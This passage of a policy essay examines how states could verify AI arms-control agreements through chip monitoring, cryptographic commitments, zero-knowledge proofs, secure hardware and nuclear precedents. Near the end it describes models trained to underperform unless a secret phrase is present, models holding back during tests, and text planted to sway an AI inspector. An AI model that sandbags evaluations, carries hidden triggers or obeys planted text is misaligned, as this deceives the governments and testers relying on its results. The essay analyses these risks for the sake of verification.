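Giving a model more computing time when it is used can also raise its performance, as AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview showed, so a state could stay below a limit on training and use its chips for longer attempts instead. Monitoring such use is harder than monitoring training because the verifier has to know about every copy of the model that is running.

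A developer can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. The stronger model's training may have taken a hundred times as much compute, but none of that appears in the records of the country that copies it. Dodge and Hochberg write that DeepSeek "almost certainly" trained its model on the outputs of Western ones, though they cite no evidence. If they are right, an estimate of the model's capability based on DeepSeek's own compute would have been too low.

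Stealing a model's weights is quicker still and requires no training. Scher and Thiergart say that securing weights against the most capable states could take many years. Until then, a government could truthfully report that nobody on its territory had trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP while its intelligence agency was running a stolen one.

Evidence about chips can therefore support the claim "we have not trained such a model" much better than "we do not have one". It also helps bound how many copies of a stolen model a state could be running, because thousands of copies need many chips, though a small team using a few copies could escape notice.

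### Three plans for a monitoring system

Baker and colleagues describe four ways a state could cheat. It could lie about how it used its chips, report a forbidden use truthfully and hope that nobody notices, use declared data centres for undeclared work, or build secret ones. A verification system has to guard against all four, and is roughly as strong as its weakest part. If it would catch 90 per cent of false records but only 20 per cent of secret data centres, a state trying to avoid detection will build a secret data centre.

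They propose six layers, each of which could in principle cover all four kinds of cheating.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip's own signed record of its work | Past versions had serious flaws, and fixing them may mean replacing the chips |
| Network taps | A sample of the data passing between chips | The best versions need redesigned networking equipment |
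| Sensors | Power draw and similar measurements | They are imprecise, and the methods of analysis are incomplete |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A cheat may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers from staff | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepts and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The last three layers are the closest to ready because they need no new technology. They rely on a secret project involving many people who might reveal it. The published credits for GPT-4 list 287 contributors, and those for Gemini list 1,254. Baker and colleagues warn that this protection will weaken as AI systems do more of the work. They consider the technical layers probably possible to circumvent until researchers solve a list of problems, and they give no date for that. Replacing 4 million H100s at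 $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Their working paper had not been formally peer reviewed, and it covers only activities that use thousands of chips for months.

Scher and Thiergart roughly estimate each tool's feasibility and development time, assuming the cheater is a major state willing to spend billions of dollars.

| Tool | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
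| Slow links between pods of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of what enters and leaves data centres | High | Under 2 years |
| Locating chips by how fast they answer a signal | High | 2–4 years |
| Repeating parts of declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Tamper-proof processors that monitor AI chips | Medium | 2–5 years |

Their main argument is that access can make up for missing technology. Two governments that wanted an agreement next year could let inspectors count chips, install cameras and even read code. Governments that refused such access would have to wait for devices that could provide the same information without it. The estimates cover only the technical work, not the time Washington and Beijing would need to agree on letting inspectors in.

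Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on what data centres compute now, but could after five years of serious effort. They propose using monitoring hardware to commit each data centre to a record of its work, then checking that record in a neutral data centre that both sides had built and inspected. They think several months of focused work might be enough to design, build and deploy monitoring devices outside the AI chips, whereas new features inside the chips would take several years to spread.

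The plans disagree on some important points. Scher and Thiergart expect a secure processor beside each AI chip to take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install, much longer than "several months". Baker and colleagues are even more cautious, listing unsolved problems in interpreting what external devices record. They also think each personnel layer might work as a verification system on its own, while Harack and colleagues consider evidence from staff too unreliable for an agreement to depend mainly on it. Harack and colleagues' view seems safer for a closed project in a country where a whistleblower risks prison, although even there a defector or a spy might reveal something that no sensor had detected.

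Under all three plans, counting and inspecting could start soon, but confidential checks of computation need years of work. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the teams overlap. Scher co-wrote the Harack report, and Miles Brundage co-wrote both that report and Baker's. Serious work had also not begun when the teams wrote. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for one leading family of monitoring devices in 2024, and expected $2 million to $10 million more for related work in 2025.

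### Whether AI can be counted and capped

Dodge and Hochberg think the whole approach rests on a category error. Arms control counts weapons and sets a maximum, they argue, but AI is a general-purpose capability, like an industrial base. The same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with "no inspectable change in inventory". They add that computing hours, weights and engineering talent cannot be inspected or capped. The United States should instead keep chips and chip-making tools out of its rivals' hands. (Their closing note discloses that the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section that contains this argument and the smuggling cases, which is a reason to check its facts, though not to dismiss its reasoning.)

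Neither a chip count nor a training record could show whether a model will write briefs or phishing messages, so a treaty that permitted one and banned the other would need other evidence. Model weights are another problem, because anyone with access to them can copy them.

Scher and colleagues reply in effect that frontier AI depends on thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, which makes the chips practical to count. A limit on the size of training runs also applies to civilian and military models alike, so nobody has to tell them apart. Export controls, which Dodge and Hochberg prefer, depend on knowing where chips go, so if tracking is too poor for a treaty, it is also too poor for an embargo. However, an embargo that some buyers evade may still slow a rival down, while a treaty that one side violates may slow only the side that obeys it.

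Their deeper worry is that China will sign an agreement and ignore it, while American courts hold the United States to its word. Verification is meant to deal with this danger, but it can only expose cheating. In their own example, the other powers knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War and did not act.

The objection gets stronger over time as the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. A cap on compute is a reasonable substitute for a cap on capability if that requirement changes slowly, but a poor one if it falls sixteenfold in a year. It would be sensible to treat chip limits as temporary and give them an expiry date, although most people don't think of arms control that way.

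### Military systems

Inferring capability from chips, energy and training computation fails for small models. Suppose an arms manufacturer trains a model to recognise targets, using eight H100s for a week. At the speeds assumed earlier, this takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fifth of the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would begin monitoring. The eight chips draw about 10 kilowatts, far too little for a satellite or a power company to detect. The finished model may run on a single chip inside a drone.

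Inspecting the drone would not settle much, because two identical aircraft may carry different software. One version might wait for an operator's command and the other might not, and a technician could replace one with the other after the inspector left. Access to the code would help, but it would also show a rival how the weapon finds its targets and perhaps how to fool it.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare this with a problem from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart with a neutron detector because their warheads were arranged differently and gave off different patterns of neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement for AI. Researchers are trying to predict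 a model's behavior from its internal workings, but experts don't yet generally accept the results as conclusive.

Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. They are more pessimistic about these rules than about any other kind of agreement they rate, though their report is otherwise fairly hopeful.

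Larger military systems may be easier to monitor. The US armed forces are developing a command network, called CJADC2, in which AI sorts and analyses information for commanders. Where such systems run on large clusters of chips, the tools for monitoring civilian data centres could in principle work, but few militaries would let a rival's inspectors near the clusters. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres built in shipping containers, which inspectors could check before the military moved them to a secret location. They also advise governments to keep ordinary AI data centres away from sensitive bases, so that secrecy about the base does not prevent inspection of the chips.

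None of this would help much with the understanding on human involvement that Bessent described, because the computation looks the same whether or not an officer considers the machine's advice. Inspectors could count drone airframes or watch the factories, which would limit how many drones a state could field but would not show whether any of them can attack without an operator.

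## Proving a claim without revealing the system

To confirm a claim about chips or training, an inspector usually has to see more than the claim covers. An American inspector who repeats part of a Chinese training run could copy the weights, and a Chinese inspector who counts chips in an American data centre also learns how the building is laid out and powered. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls this the transparency-security trade-off, because access that lets a rival confirm a state's compliance may also reveal something the rival could exploit. Coe and Vaynman think this trade-off is the main reason states so rarely agree to limit their weapons.

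### Two requirements for a deal

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B could arm in secret, and state A offers it a reward for not doing so. A's monitoring must be good enough that B expects cheating to leave it worse off. But it must not reveal so much that A would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep its side of the bargain.

Let *q* be the chance that a secret programme succeeds within a given period, and *m* the chance that monitoring exposes one that hasn't yet succeeded. Success would be worth *G* to B, and the attempt costs *k*. B forfeits a reward worth *S* once A finds out, either through monitoring or because the finished weapon appears. Leaving out a small adjustment for time, B has no reason to cheat if

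(*q* + *m*(1 − *q*)) × *S* ≥ *q* × *G* − *k*

Suppose *G* is 10, *k* is 0.2 and *S* is 2. If the programme has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in each period, A's monitoring must detect at least a third of unfinished programmes. If the chance is 20 per cent, it must detect about 88 per cent of them. A state that already has the chips may need only weeks or months to train a banned model, so an AI agreement is likely to need close monitoring.

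*m* has an upper limit because too much access could teach A enough about B's defences to make an attack attractive. Suppose A would prefer to attack if it had enough access to catch more than 60 per cent of programmes. In the slower case, the two sides can settle on any level between 33 and 60 per cent, but in the faster case no level works. If A's spies and satellites can reach the necessary level by themselves, B doesn't have to let anyone in. Coe and Vaynman find that most Cold War agreements covered weapons that could be monitored this way.

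Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring revealed compliance and nothing else, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. This is a strong argument for developing techniques that verify one claim and reveal nothing more. But the proof assumes that inspectors with enough access would be certain to detect cheating, which is doubtful for a stolen model running on a few chips.

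Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other states, and the United States invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany remained inferior. The powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count. Coe and Vaynman chose their cases for variety, so the cases are better evidence that the trade-off between transparency and security can prevent agreements than of how often it does.

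### Where AI data centres and models fall

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) rates 24 military technologies on two variables, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which depends on a technology's appearance, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Inspecting a widely used technology is more likely to expose secrets unrelated to the agreement.

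| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Best prospects for agreement: long-range ballistic missiles | Inspections reveal too much, but states can often do without them: warships, aircraft |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | States need intrusive inspections and can usually tolerate them: nuclear technology | "Dead zone" with the worst prospects: drones, cyber weapons, spacecraft since the 1970s |

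Armed spacecraft became harder to tell from harmless ones as the technology changed. In the 1960s, American intelligence could distinguish scientific satellites from armed ones, and the treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit contained no verification provisions. By the late 1970s, a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might disclose too much about American systems.

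*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large training clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. A cluster is a big industrial installation with obvious power and cooling needs, but the same machines may serve online customers, intelligence analysts and weapons designers. Its position in the table therefore depends on the claim being verified. "This site holds 50,000 chips" resembles claims about warships, because an observer can check it without knowing what the chips do, while "This site has not trained a model for planning attacks" falls in the dead zone.

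A military AI model's weights file looks like any other, and a user can put a civilian model to military use by changing its instructions. Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges" for these reasons. They suggest that states regulate behaviour, such as attacks on hospitals, instead of capabilities, although states could then respond only after the damage was done.

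Their forecast assumes that an inspector would have to study an AI system's inner workings to learn whether it complies. Cryptography and secure machines might show this without that access. States can also choose how far to mix military and civilian AI. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but they eventually accepted inspections. The plants were civilian and separate from the armed forces, so inspectors could learn little there about West Germany's army.

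### Turning a secret measurement into yes or no

Nuclear negotiators faced a similar problem with warheads. Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked together on the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002 according to Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative*. The two countries wanted to place plutonium from their weapons under IAEA monitoring while some of it was still in secret shapes. According to the IAEA, its inspectors had to reach credible conclusions of their own without learning anything about how the weapons were designed or made.

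The solution was an information barrier, a sealed system that takes a secret measurement and displays only whether the object passes. The instruments recorded gamma rays and neutrons from a closed container, and a computer behind the barrier compared the readings with agreed limits on three attributes. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* lists these as the presence of plutonium, its mix of isotopes and its mass. Political changes in Moscow and Washington ended the project before either country used the system, though scientists demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

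Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, tried the idea in a mock dismantlement in June 2009. They swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed host and Britain the non-nuclear inspector. The UK government (2010) reported that they tested two prototypes of a jointly designed barrier. According to Hoibraten (2011), each country built one, and the device showed a green light if it detected fissile material and a red light if it did not. Radioactive cobalt stood in for fissile material, so the exercise tested the procedure and the equipment but not the ability to recognise a real warhead.

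Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* explains that the host must be sure such a box leaks nothing, while the inspector must be sure that nobody has rigged it. The box usually stays with the host between inspections, which gives the host time to tamper with it. Hiding the measurement also makes the system more complicated, and so harder for either side to examine.

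Agreed limits create another weakness, because the host knows exactly which kinds of cheating will pass. If the green light requires two kilograms of plutonium and a warhead contains four, the host could remove nearly half. A limit such as "below 20 per cent on this test" has the same weakness, since a developer knows how badly its model must perform to pass.

Even good equipment may not be enough if the people involved lose confidence in each other. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes an exercise in 2010 and 2011 in which confidence in the process was easy to disrupt, even though the participants came from two close allies, the US and the UK.

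### A warhead test that records no secret

Glaser and colleagues wanted a test that would never record the secret. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) credit the idea to the computer scientists Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, who introduced it in the 1980s.

Glaser and colleagues illustrate this kind of proof with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to convince Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts them. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts those too. If the two totals match, the bags held the same number of marbles, but Bob can't work out that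 number because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets. If Alice had rigged one pair, Bob would have only a one in ten chance of leaving that pair for last.

For warheads, the inspector compares a test item with a reference item that both sides accept as genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through each item and would normally produce an image on the detectors behind it. Before the test, the host secretly loads the detectors with the negative of that image. If the host expects 3,000 neutrons at one spot and the agreed total is 5,000, it loads 2,000 there. A genuine item brings every spot to about 5,000, so the inspector sees a blank image, while a fake leaves a visible pattern.

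A host with a fake might try to load the detectors with a negative that matches it. To guard against this, the inspector randomly chooses which set of detectors to use with which item, which exposes a mismatched set half the time. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

In simulations, the 2012 version of the test distinguished a genuine item from one missing 800 grams of plutonium and from one with lead in place of plutonium. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) also reports high accuracy with "zero information" revealed. Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports that Philippe and colleagues then showed in an experiment that they could compare objects this way.

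The test shows only that two items match. If the host supplies a fake as the reference item, a second fake will pass. Similarly, a proof about an AI model can be sound but concern the wrong model.

### Fixing which model the claim is about

Suppose Beijing claims that an unpublished Chinese model scores below 20 per cent on a test of network attacks. American testers write 500 tasks for the test and keep them secret. The Chinese company won't hand over the model's weights. The Americans won't show the company their tasks until it has settled on a model, because the company could otherwise train the model to fail them.

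The company can fix its choice of model with a cryptographic commitment. It adds a long random number to the file of weights and runs the result through a public formula called a hash function, which produces a short string of characters. It gives the US government the string and keeps the file. Hashing a one-terabyte file takes about 17 minutes at a gigabyte a second. The random number stops the government from checking whether the company's file matches a model it already has.

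If the company later substitutes another file, the string will no longer match. Both sides have to trust that nobody can find two files that produce the same string, an assumption that much of internet security already relies on. The string doesn't show what the file contains, so the company could have committed to a broken model or to a file that isn't a model at all. The company should also commit to the software it will run with the model, because weaker software would lower the score. The Americans can commit to their tasks in the same way, so the company can later confirm that they didn't change the test.

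There are several ways to get from the committed model to a believable score.

| Technique | Who sees the secrets | Main cost | What both sides must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The company sees the tasks | Far more computing than the test itself | The mathematics and the marking program |
| Secure chip | Nobody, if the chip works | A little more computing than an ordinary test | The chip's designer and manufacturer |
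| Jointly guarded facility | Nobody, if the facility is secure | Equipment, construction and guards | Their own inspection of the machines and the building |
| Trusted inspecting model | The inspecting model, until its erasure | Running a second model in a sealed machine | The second model's judgement, and the machine |

### Proving a score with mathematics

Once the Americans have the commitment, they can reveal the tasks. The company runs the model on all 500, and it gets 74 right, or about 15 per cent. South and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a developer could publish a result like this with a zero-knowledge proof, so that outsiders could check the score without seeing the weights.

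A model answers a question by carrying out a very long list of additions and multiplications. The company records every step and encodes the record so that one false step would create errors in many places. It commits to the encoded record and then has to open a few places chosen by random challenges. Random numbers mixed into the record keep the opened places from revealing the weights. The Americans receive a short proof that the committed file, run with the agreed software on these 500 tasks, got fewer than 100 right, and they need not learn that the exact number was 74.

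The company has to do much more computing to make the proof than to run the model, because the proof covers every step of the arithmetic. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) cites proofs from 2021 for image-recognition networks and from 2024 for large language models, as well as proofs that a developer trained a model the way it claims.

Proving the result of a long hacking test is much harder than proving one answer. Ruling out a success rate above 1 per cent on AISI's simulated network attack would take 299 failed attempts, which could use about 30 billion tokens. If a proof took, to take an illustrative figure, a thousand times as much computing as the run it covered, the company would need enough computing to process 30 trillion tokens. Even a much smaller factor would make a large test of agents expensive. Zero-knowledge proofs look more practical for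 tests with short answers.

The Americans also need new tasks for each test, because once the company has seen them, it can train its next model on them or train it to fail them.

### When the marking needs outside help

A program can easily check whether a password is right, but checking whether a model's instructions for making a nerve agent would work may require a chemist or a laboratory. Chiesa and colleagues prove that no zero-knowledge method can cover every computation that consults an outside source of this kind. This holds even if both sides can spend much longer on the proof than the computation takes.

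For example, a company might claim that its secret drug molecule has passed a set of laboratory tests. To find out whether the company made up the results, a business partner would have to ask the laboratory about the molecule, which means submitting its structure and therefore knowing it. The formal proof uses the same reasoning with a source that gives random answers. It rules out a method that works for every case, but a zero-knowledge method might still exist for a particular test.

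Chiesa and colleagues also offer a way around the problem. The outside source attaches to each answer a digital signature that anyone can check but only the source can produce. The company then proves in zero knowledge that a set of signed answers supports its score. This works for every such computation, given a standard assumption about hash functions. The verifier can check the proof quickly.

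The signer still sees whatever it has to judge. For the nerve-agent test, both governments would have to trust the same chemist to read the model's instructions, mark them honestly, keep them secret and protect the signing key. Washington could check the total mathematically without reading the instructions, but it would depend on the chemist for every mark.

### Secure chips

With a secure chip, neither side has to show its secrets to the other. The company and the testers agree on a program that loads the model, sets the tasks, marks the answers and reveals only whether the score is below 20 per cent. The chip starts the program in a sealed part of its memory and computes the program's fingerprint. It then signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built in, producing a report called an attestation.

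Both sides check the attestation before sending the keys that unlock the encrypted weights and tasks. The program confirms that the weights match the commitment, runs the test, has the chip sign the result, and then erases everything else. The chip runs the model directly, without proving each step of the arithmetic, so this method suits long tests with practice networks. The tasks stay secret, so the testers can reuse them.

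The signature can be trusted only if its key stays secret. Anyone who extracts the key can sign a report about a test that never took place, and a state that has the chip in its own building can spend months trying to extract it. The designer or manufacturer might also have left a backdoor in the chip. These risks are a particular problem between the United States and China, because a Chinese company using an American chip would be trusting a rival's design with its model's weights, and the American testers would be sending their tasks to a machine in Chinese hands.

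Baker and colleagues would address this with published chip designs that many experts from different countries have examined. An inspector would still need to confirm that the finished chip matches the published design. Baker and colleagues list scanning a chip to confirm this as an unsolved research problem.

### A jointly guarded facility

The two governments could instead put the test machines in a building they both control. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that could serve this purpose, and Baker and colleagues propose a smaller "trusted cluster". A test needs far fewer chips than training does, so the building could be small.

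Each side might supply half the machines and let the other choose some at random to take apart. If ten machines in a hundred contain a hidden transmitter, an inspector who dismantles ten has about a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one machine is rigged, the chance is 10 per cent. These figures hold only if the inspector would recognise the transmitter, which is much harder to do when it is part of a chip.

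The two sides then seal the machines in a shielded room with no outside connection. Chinese couriers bring the encrypted weights and American couriers bring the tasks. The agreed program runs the test and shows the result on a simple display. Afterwards, both sides watch technicians destroy the storage drives.

The testers could get closer to the model's best performance here than with a proof of a single run. Before the drives are destroyed, their program could try thousands of instructions, give the model more tools or train it further. But they would have to plan this in advance, because a person who watched the model's answers and adjusted the test would learn a lot about the model.

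The company would be taking a serious risk. A leak from a warhead inspection might reveal part of a design, but the rival would still have to build the weapon, whereas leaked weights would give it a working model. A government might therefore accept the facility for an ordinary commercial model but refuse to bring its best one.

### A trusted model as the inspector

Some questions are too vague for an agreed program to answer. The Americans might want to know whether the Chinese model was holding back during the test. Checking this would mean reading thousands of pages of the model's reasoning. In 2025, Shumailov and colleagues proposed that a trusted AI model could do this kind of work. It would see the secret material, report one answer and then be erased.

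In the Chinese case, both sides would first examine the inspecting model and agree on its instructions. They would then put it in a sealed machine with the records of the test. The model would read the records and choose one of the permitted answers, perhaps "signs of holding back", "no such signs" or "unclear". The machine would release that answer and erase the records and the model's working memory. This requires the sealed machine and enough computing power to run the inspecting model over the records.

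This method could also provide the outside judgements that Chiesa and colleagues need, if secure hardware ran the inspecting model and signed its answers. The machine's owners can erase the model afterwards, whereas a human chemist would remember what they had read and might pass it on.

The drawback is that both sides have to trust the model's judgement. The AI judges in the joint tests that Seah and colleagues report often disagreed with human reviewers. One government might also have trained the inspecting model to favour it, or the inspected company might plant text in its records that changed the verdict. Because the machine erases the records, neither side could reread them to check the verdict. The two governments could measure the model's error rate beforehand on records whose answers they already knew, but this would show only how it handled ordinary cases, and a state trying to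 deceive it would look for unusual ones.

### What "below 20 per cent" leaves open

Even if one of these methods works perfectly, Washington knows only that a particular file, run with particular software, scored below 20 per cent on 500 particular tasks, not whether those tasks cover the attacks it fears. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about rules in general: even if an inspector can verify that a model scores below an agreed level, someone still has to show that the level addresses the danger.

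The result also does not rule out a higher score with better software or further training. A company could train its model to fail unless the instructions contained a secret phrase. A zero-knowledge proof of the low score would still pass, because the commitment would be valid and the arithmetic correct, but the score would understate what the model can do. A proof of a high score on tasks new to the model would not have this weakness.

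Washington also doesn't know whether China has a better model. The company could have committed to last year's version, or a military laboratory could have a model that nobody mentioned. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking what a state declares and checking that it has left nothing out. The techniques for proving a score belong to the first part. The second needs the evidence from chips and data centres. Commitments can help connect the two, because if a company commits to its weights during training, an inspector who has accounted for its chips can ask which committed model each large training run produced.

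### What repeated answers give away

One yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but several can reveal a lot. If the Americans may ask whether the score is below any level they choose, seven questions are enough to find it to the nearest percentage point, because seven answers can distinguish 128 possibilities. If they receive exact scores, they can test the model on 500 tasks and then on 499 of them. A drop from 74 correct answers to 73 shows that the model solved the missing task. By repeating this with other tasks, they could list which attacks the model can and can't carry out.

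The two sides can limit this by agreeing in advance which questions to allow and how many. It is harder to limit what the Americans learn from combining the answers with other information. Daley warns that a series of summary reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that gaps in the availability of chips may reveal how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could compare the reports with satellite pictures, job advertisements and power use. It could also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI.

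Daley therefore wants monitoring to have what he calls filterability, meaning that the parties can separate the answer about compliance from everything else. The inspected state must also be able to confirm what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He would have technical experts specify which adversary the system must withstand, then test how much it leaks when someone asks repeated questions and combines the answers with other data. He would also limit how long anyone can keep the data.

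Daley says it remains a conjecture that monitoring of large training clusters can meet this standard against a hostile state. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but says it doesn't show that a whole monitoring system is filterable. Under stated assumptions, a zero-knowledge proof can limit what its own contents reveal, but it can't hide that a company produced it on a certain day or prevent an intelligence agency from learning the rest from other sources.

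Better analysis might make agreement harder. As AI improves, monitors can detect more violations from the same data, but they can also infer more secrets. The inspected state may respond by providing less data, which leaves its rival less certain and more likely to demand further access. Daley expects this cycle to narrow the range of possible agreements unless the parties deliberately slow it down.

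If a laboratory reports only when it starts a large training run, the timing of each report reveals part of its schedule. A report every 90 days, in the same form whether or not anything has happened, would reveal less. But a state could then finish a 90-day run before its rival heard about it, and copy the model before anyone could object. Daley wants reports during training so that they arrive in time to serve as a warning, but those reports reveal the most about the laboratory's work.

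## Who could do the checking

Even with sealed machines and cryptographic proofs, people must choose the tasks, guard the room and decide what a result means. In earlier arms control, governments inspected each other, set up joint agencies or gave the work to international bodies. Scientists sometimes developed the methods before governments wanted them. These arrangements differ in what inspectors may see, how much they know, how fast they can act, and who can keep them out or block their findings.

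### Inspecting each other

The New START treaty, in force from 2011 to 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. Each country sent its own inspectors to the other's bases. In a warhead inspection, according to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the host declared how many warheads were on each deployed missile at the base. The inspectors then picked one missile and confirmed its number by looking. They could do this at short notice, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

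Each side could check up to ten missiles a year in this way. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than the host had declared, checking ten at random would give a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one missile in 400 were overloaded, inspectors would almost always miss it, but one missile hardly changes the nuclear balance. Sampling is less reassuring for AI, because a single hidden model might matter much more.

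The system worked well at first. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in the treaty's first year, each side carried out all 18 inspections it was allowed, and the two exchanged 1,800 notifications about their forces.

The United States and Russia paused inspections in 2020 because of Covid-19. Russia then refused an American inspection in August 2022, according to the State Department (2023). Moscow said that flight bans, visa problems and blocked payments after Russia invaded Ukraine had made it impossible for Russian inspectors to work in the United States, which gave the Americans a one-sided advantage (TASS, *New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*). Washington replied that it had been ready for Russian inspectors since June.

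In February 2023 Russia suspended its part in New START and stopped sending data, and the United States later withheld its own. Vladimir Putin's conditions for resuming had little to do with inspections. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* lists them as an end to American support for Ukraine and the inclusion of France and Britain in arms control talks. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, but inspectors did not return to Russian bases.

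From satellites and other national intelligence, the State Department could still say with high confidence that Russia had not gone far over the limits in 2024, but it could not say whether Russia had gone slightly over 1,550 warheads for part of the year. The department added that inspections and data exchanges would have reduced this doubt without removing it.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its main limits informally for another year, and Donald Trump had called this a good idea, but Washington never formally answered, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Six months later the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the two countries were not discussing the subject.

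Under reciprocal inspection, neither country can suppress the other's conclusions, but either can refuse to admit inspectors when relations worsen. There is also no third party to decide who is right if they disagree.

### A joint agency

Argentina and Brazil each ran nuclear programmes partly outside international inspection in the 1970s and 1980s, and each worried that the other was working towards a bomb. After both returned to civilian rule, their presidents visited each other's once-secret enrichment plants. In 1991 the two countries founded a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country's inspectors check the other's plants, but they all work for the agency and follow the same procedures.

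Argentina and Brazil each have two members on the commission that governs ABACC, so neither country can outvote the other, and the commission could deadlock over a serious accusation. The two countries dealt with this by also letting the IAEA inspect the same plants and reach its own conclusions.

Secrecy disputes still arose under ABACC. Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind panels, and in 2004 it argued with the IAEA over how much inspectors could see. They agreed on access that let inspectors account for the uranium without a full view of the centrifuges.

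A joint US-Chinese agency for AI would have some of the same advantages as ABACC, the nuclear inspection agency run by Argentina and Brazil. Each side would have its own people on the staff, and they would learn from each other. But relations between Argentina and Brazil were improving when they set up ABACC, and neither had a nuclear arsenal to protect. A US-Chinese agency would have to survive a rivalry that is still getting worse in some respects.

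### A standing international body

The IAEA has a permanent staff of inspectors and agreements with most states. Its routine work resembles accounting. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it and look for losses. They aim to notice if 8 kilograms of plutonium go missing, roughly enough for a bomb.

In 1992 North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it had separated a small amount of plutonium only once. Inspectors took samples, and the mix of isotopes indicated that it had done so several times. The agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the IAEA's board reported the country to the UN Security Council. The Council asked it to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The inspectors had detected a false declaration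 with limited access, but other states failed to stop the programme.

Undeclared sites are harder to check. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that the discovery of Iraq's covert programme in 1991, and of Iran's nuclear work, depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. It also points out that states with a Security Council veto can shield themselves and their allies. The United States and China both have a veto, so either could block the Council from acting on an AI agency's report against it.

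*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) raises a different objection to copying the IAEA. Inspectors can count centrifuges without being able to build one, but checking an AI system's capability requires an inspector as capable as the developer. This is a fair point about upper-bound claims, because only a very skilled tester can be confident that nobody else would get more out of the model. But it overstates the difficulty of checking lower-bound claims, since anyone can see that a model has broken into a practice network. According to the same paper, states accept nuclear safeguards in exchange for civilian nuclear technology. The two leading AI powers already have AI technology, so an agency would have little to offer them.

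The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a stronger power on paper. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council votes against it within 12 hours. The host may cover equipment and papers unrelated to chemical weapons, but must let the inspectors into the area within about five days of their arrival in the country.

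No state had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention by 2025, 28 years after it took effect. States have obvious reasons to be cautious, since an accuser may have to reveal how it knows about a site, will look foolish if inspectors find nothing, and invites a challenge in return. The power to request an inspection may still have deterred some cheating, although that would be hard to show. A US-China agreement that relied on challenge inspections would therefore depend on a tool that governments have been very reluctant to use.

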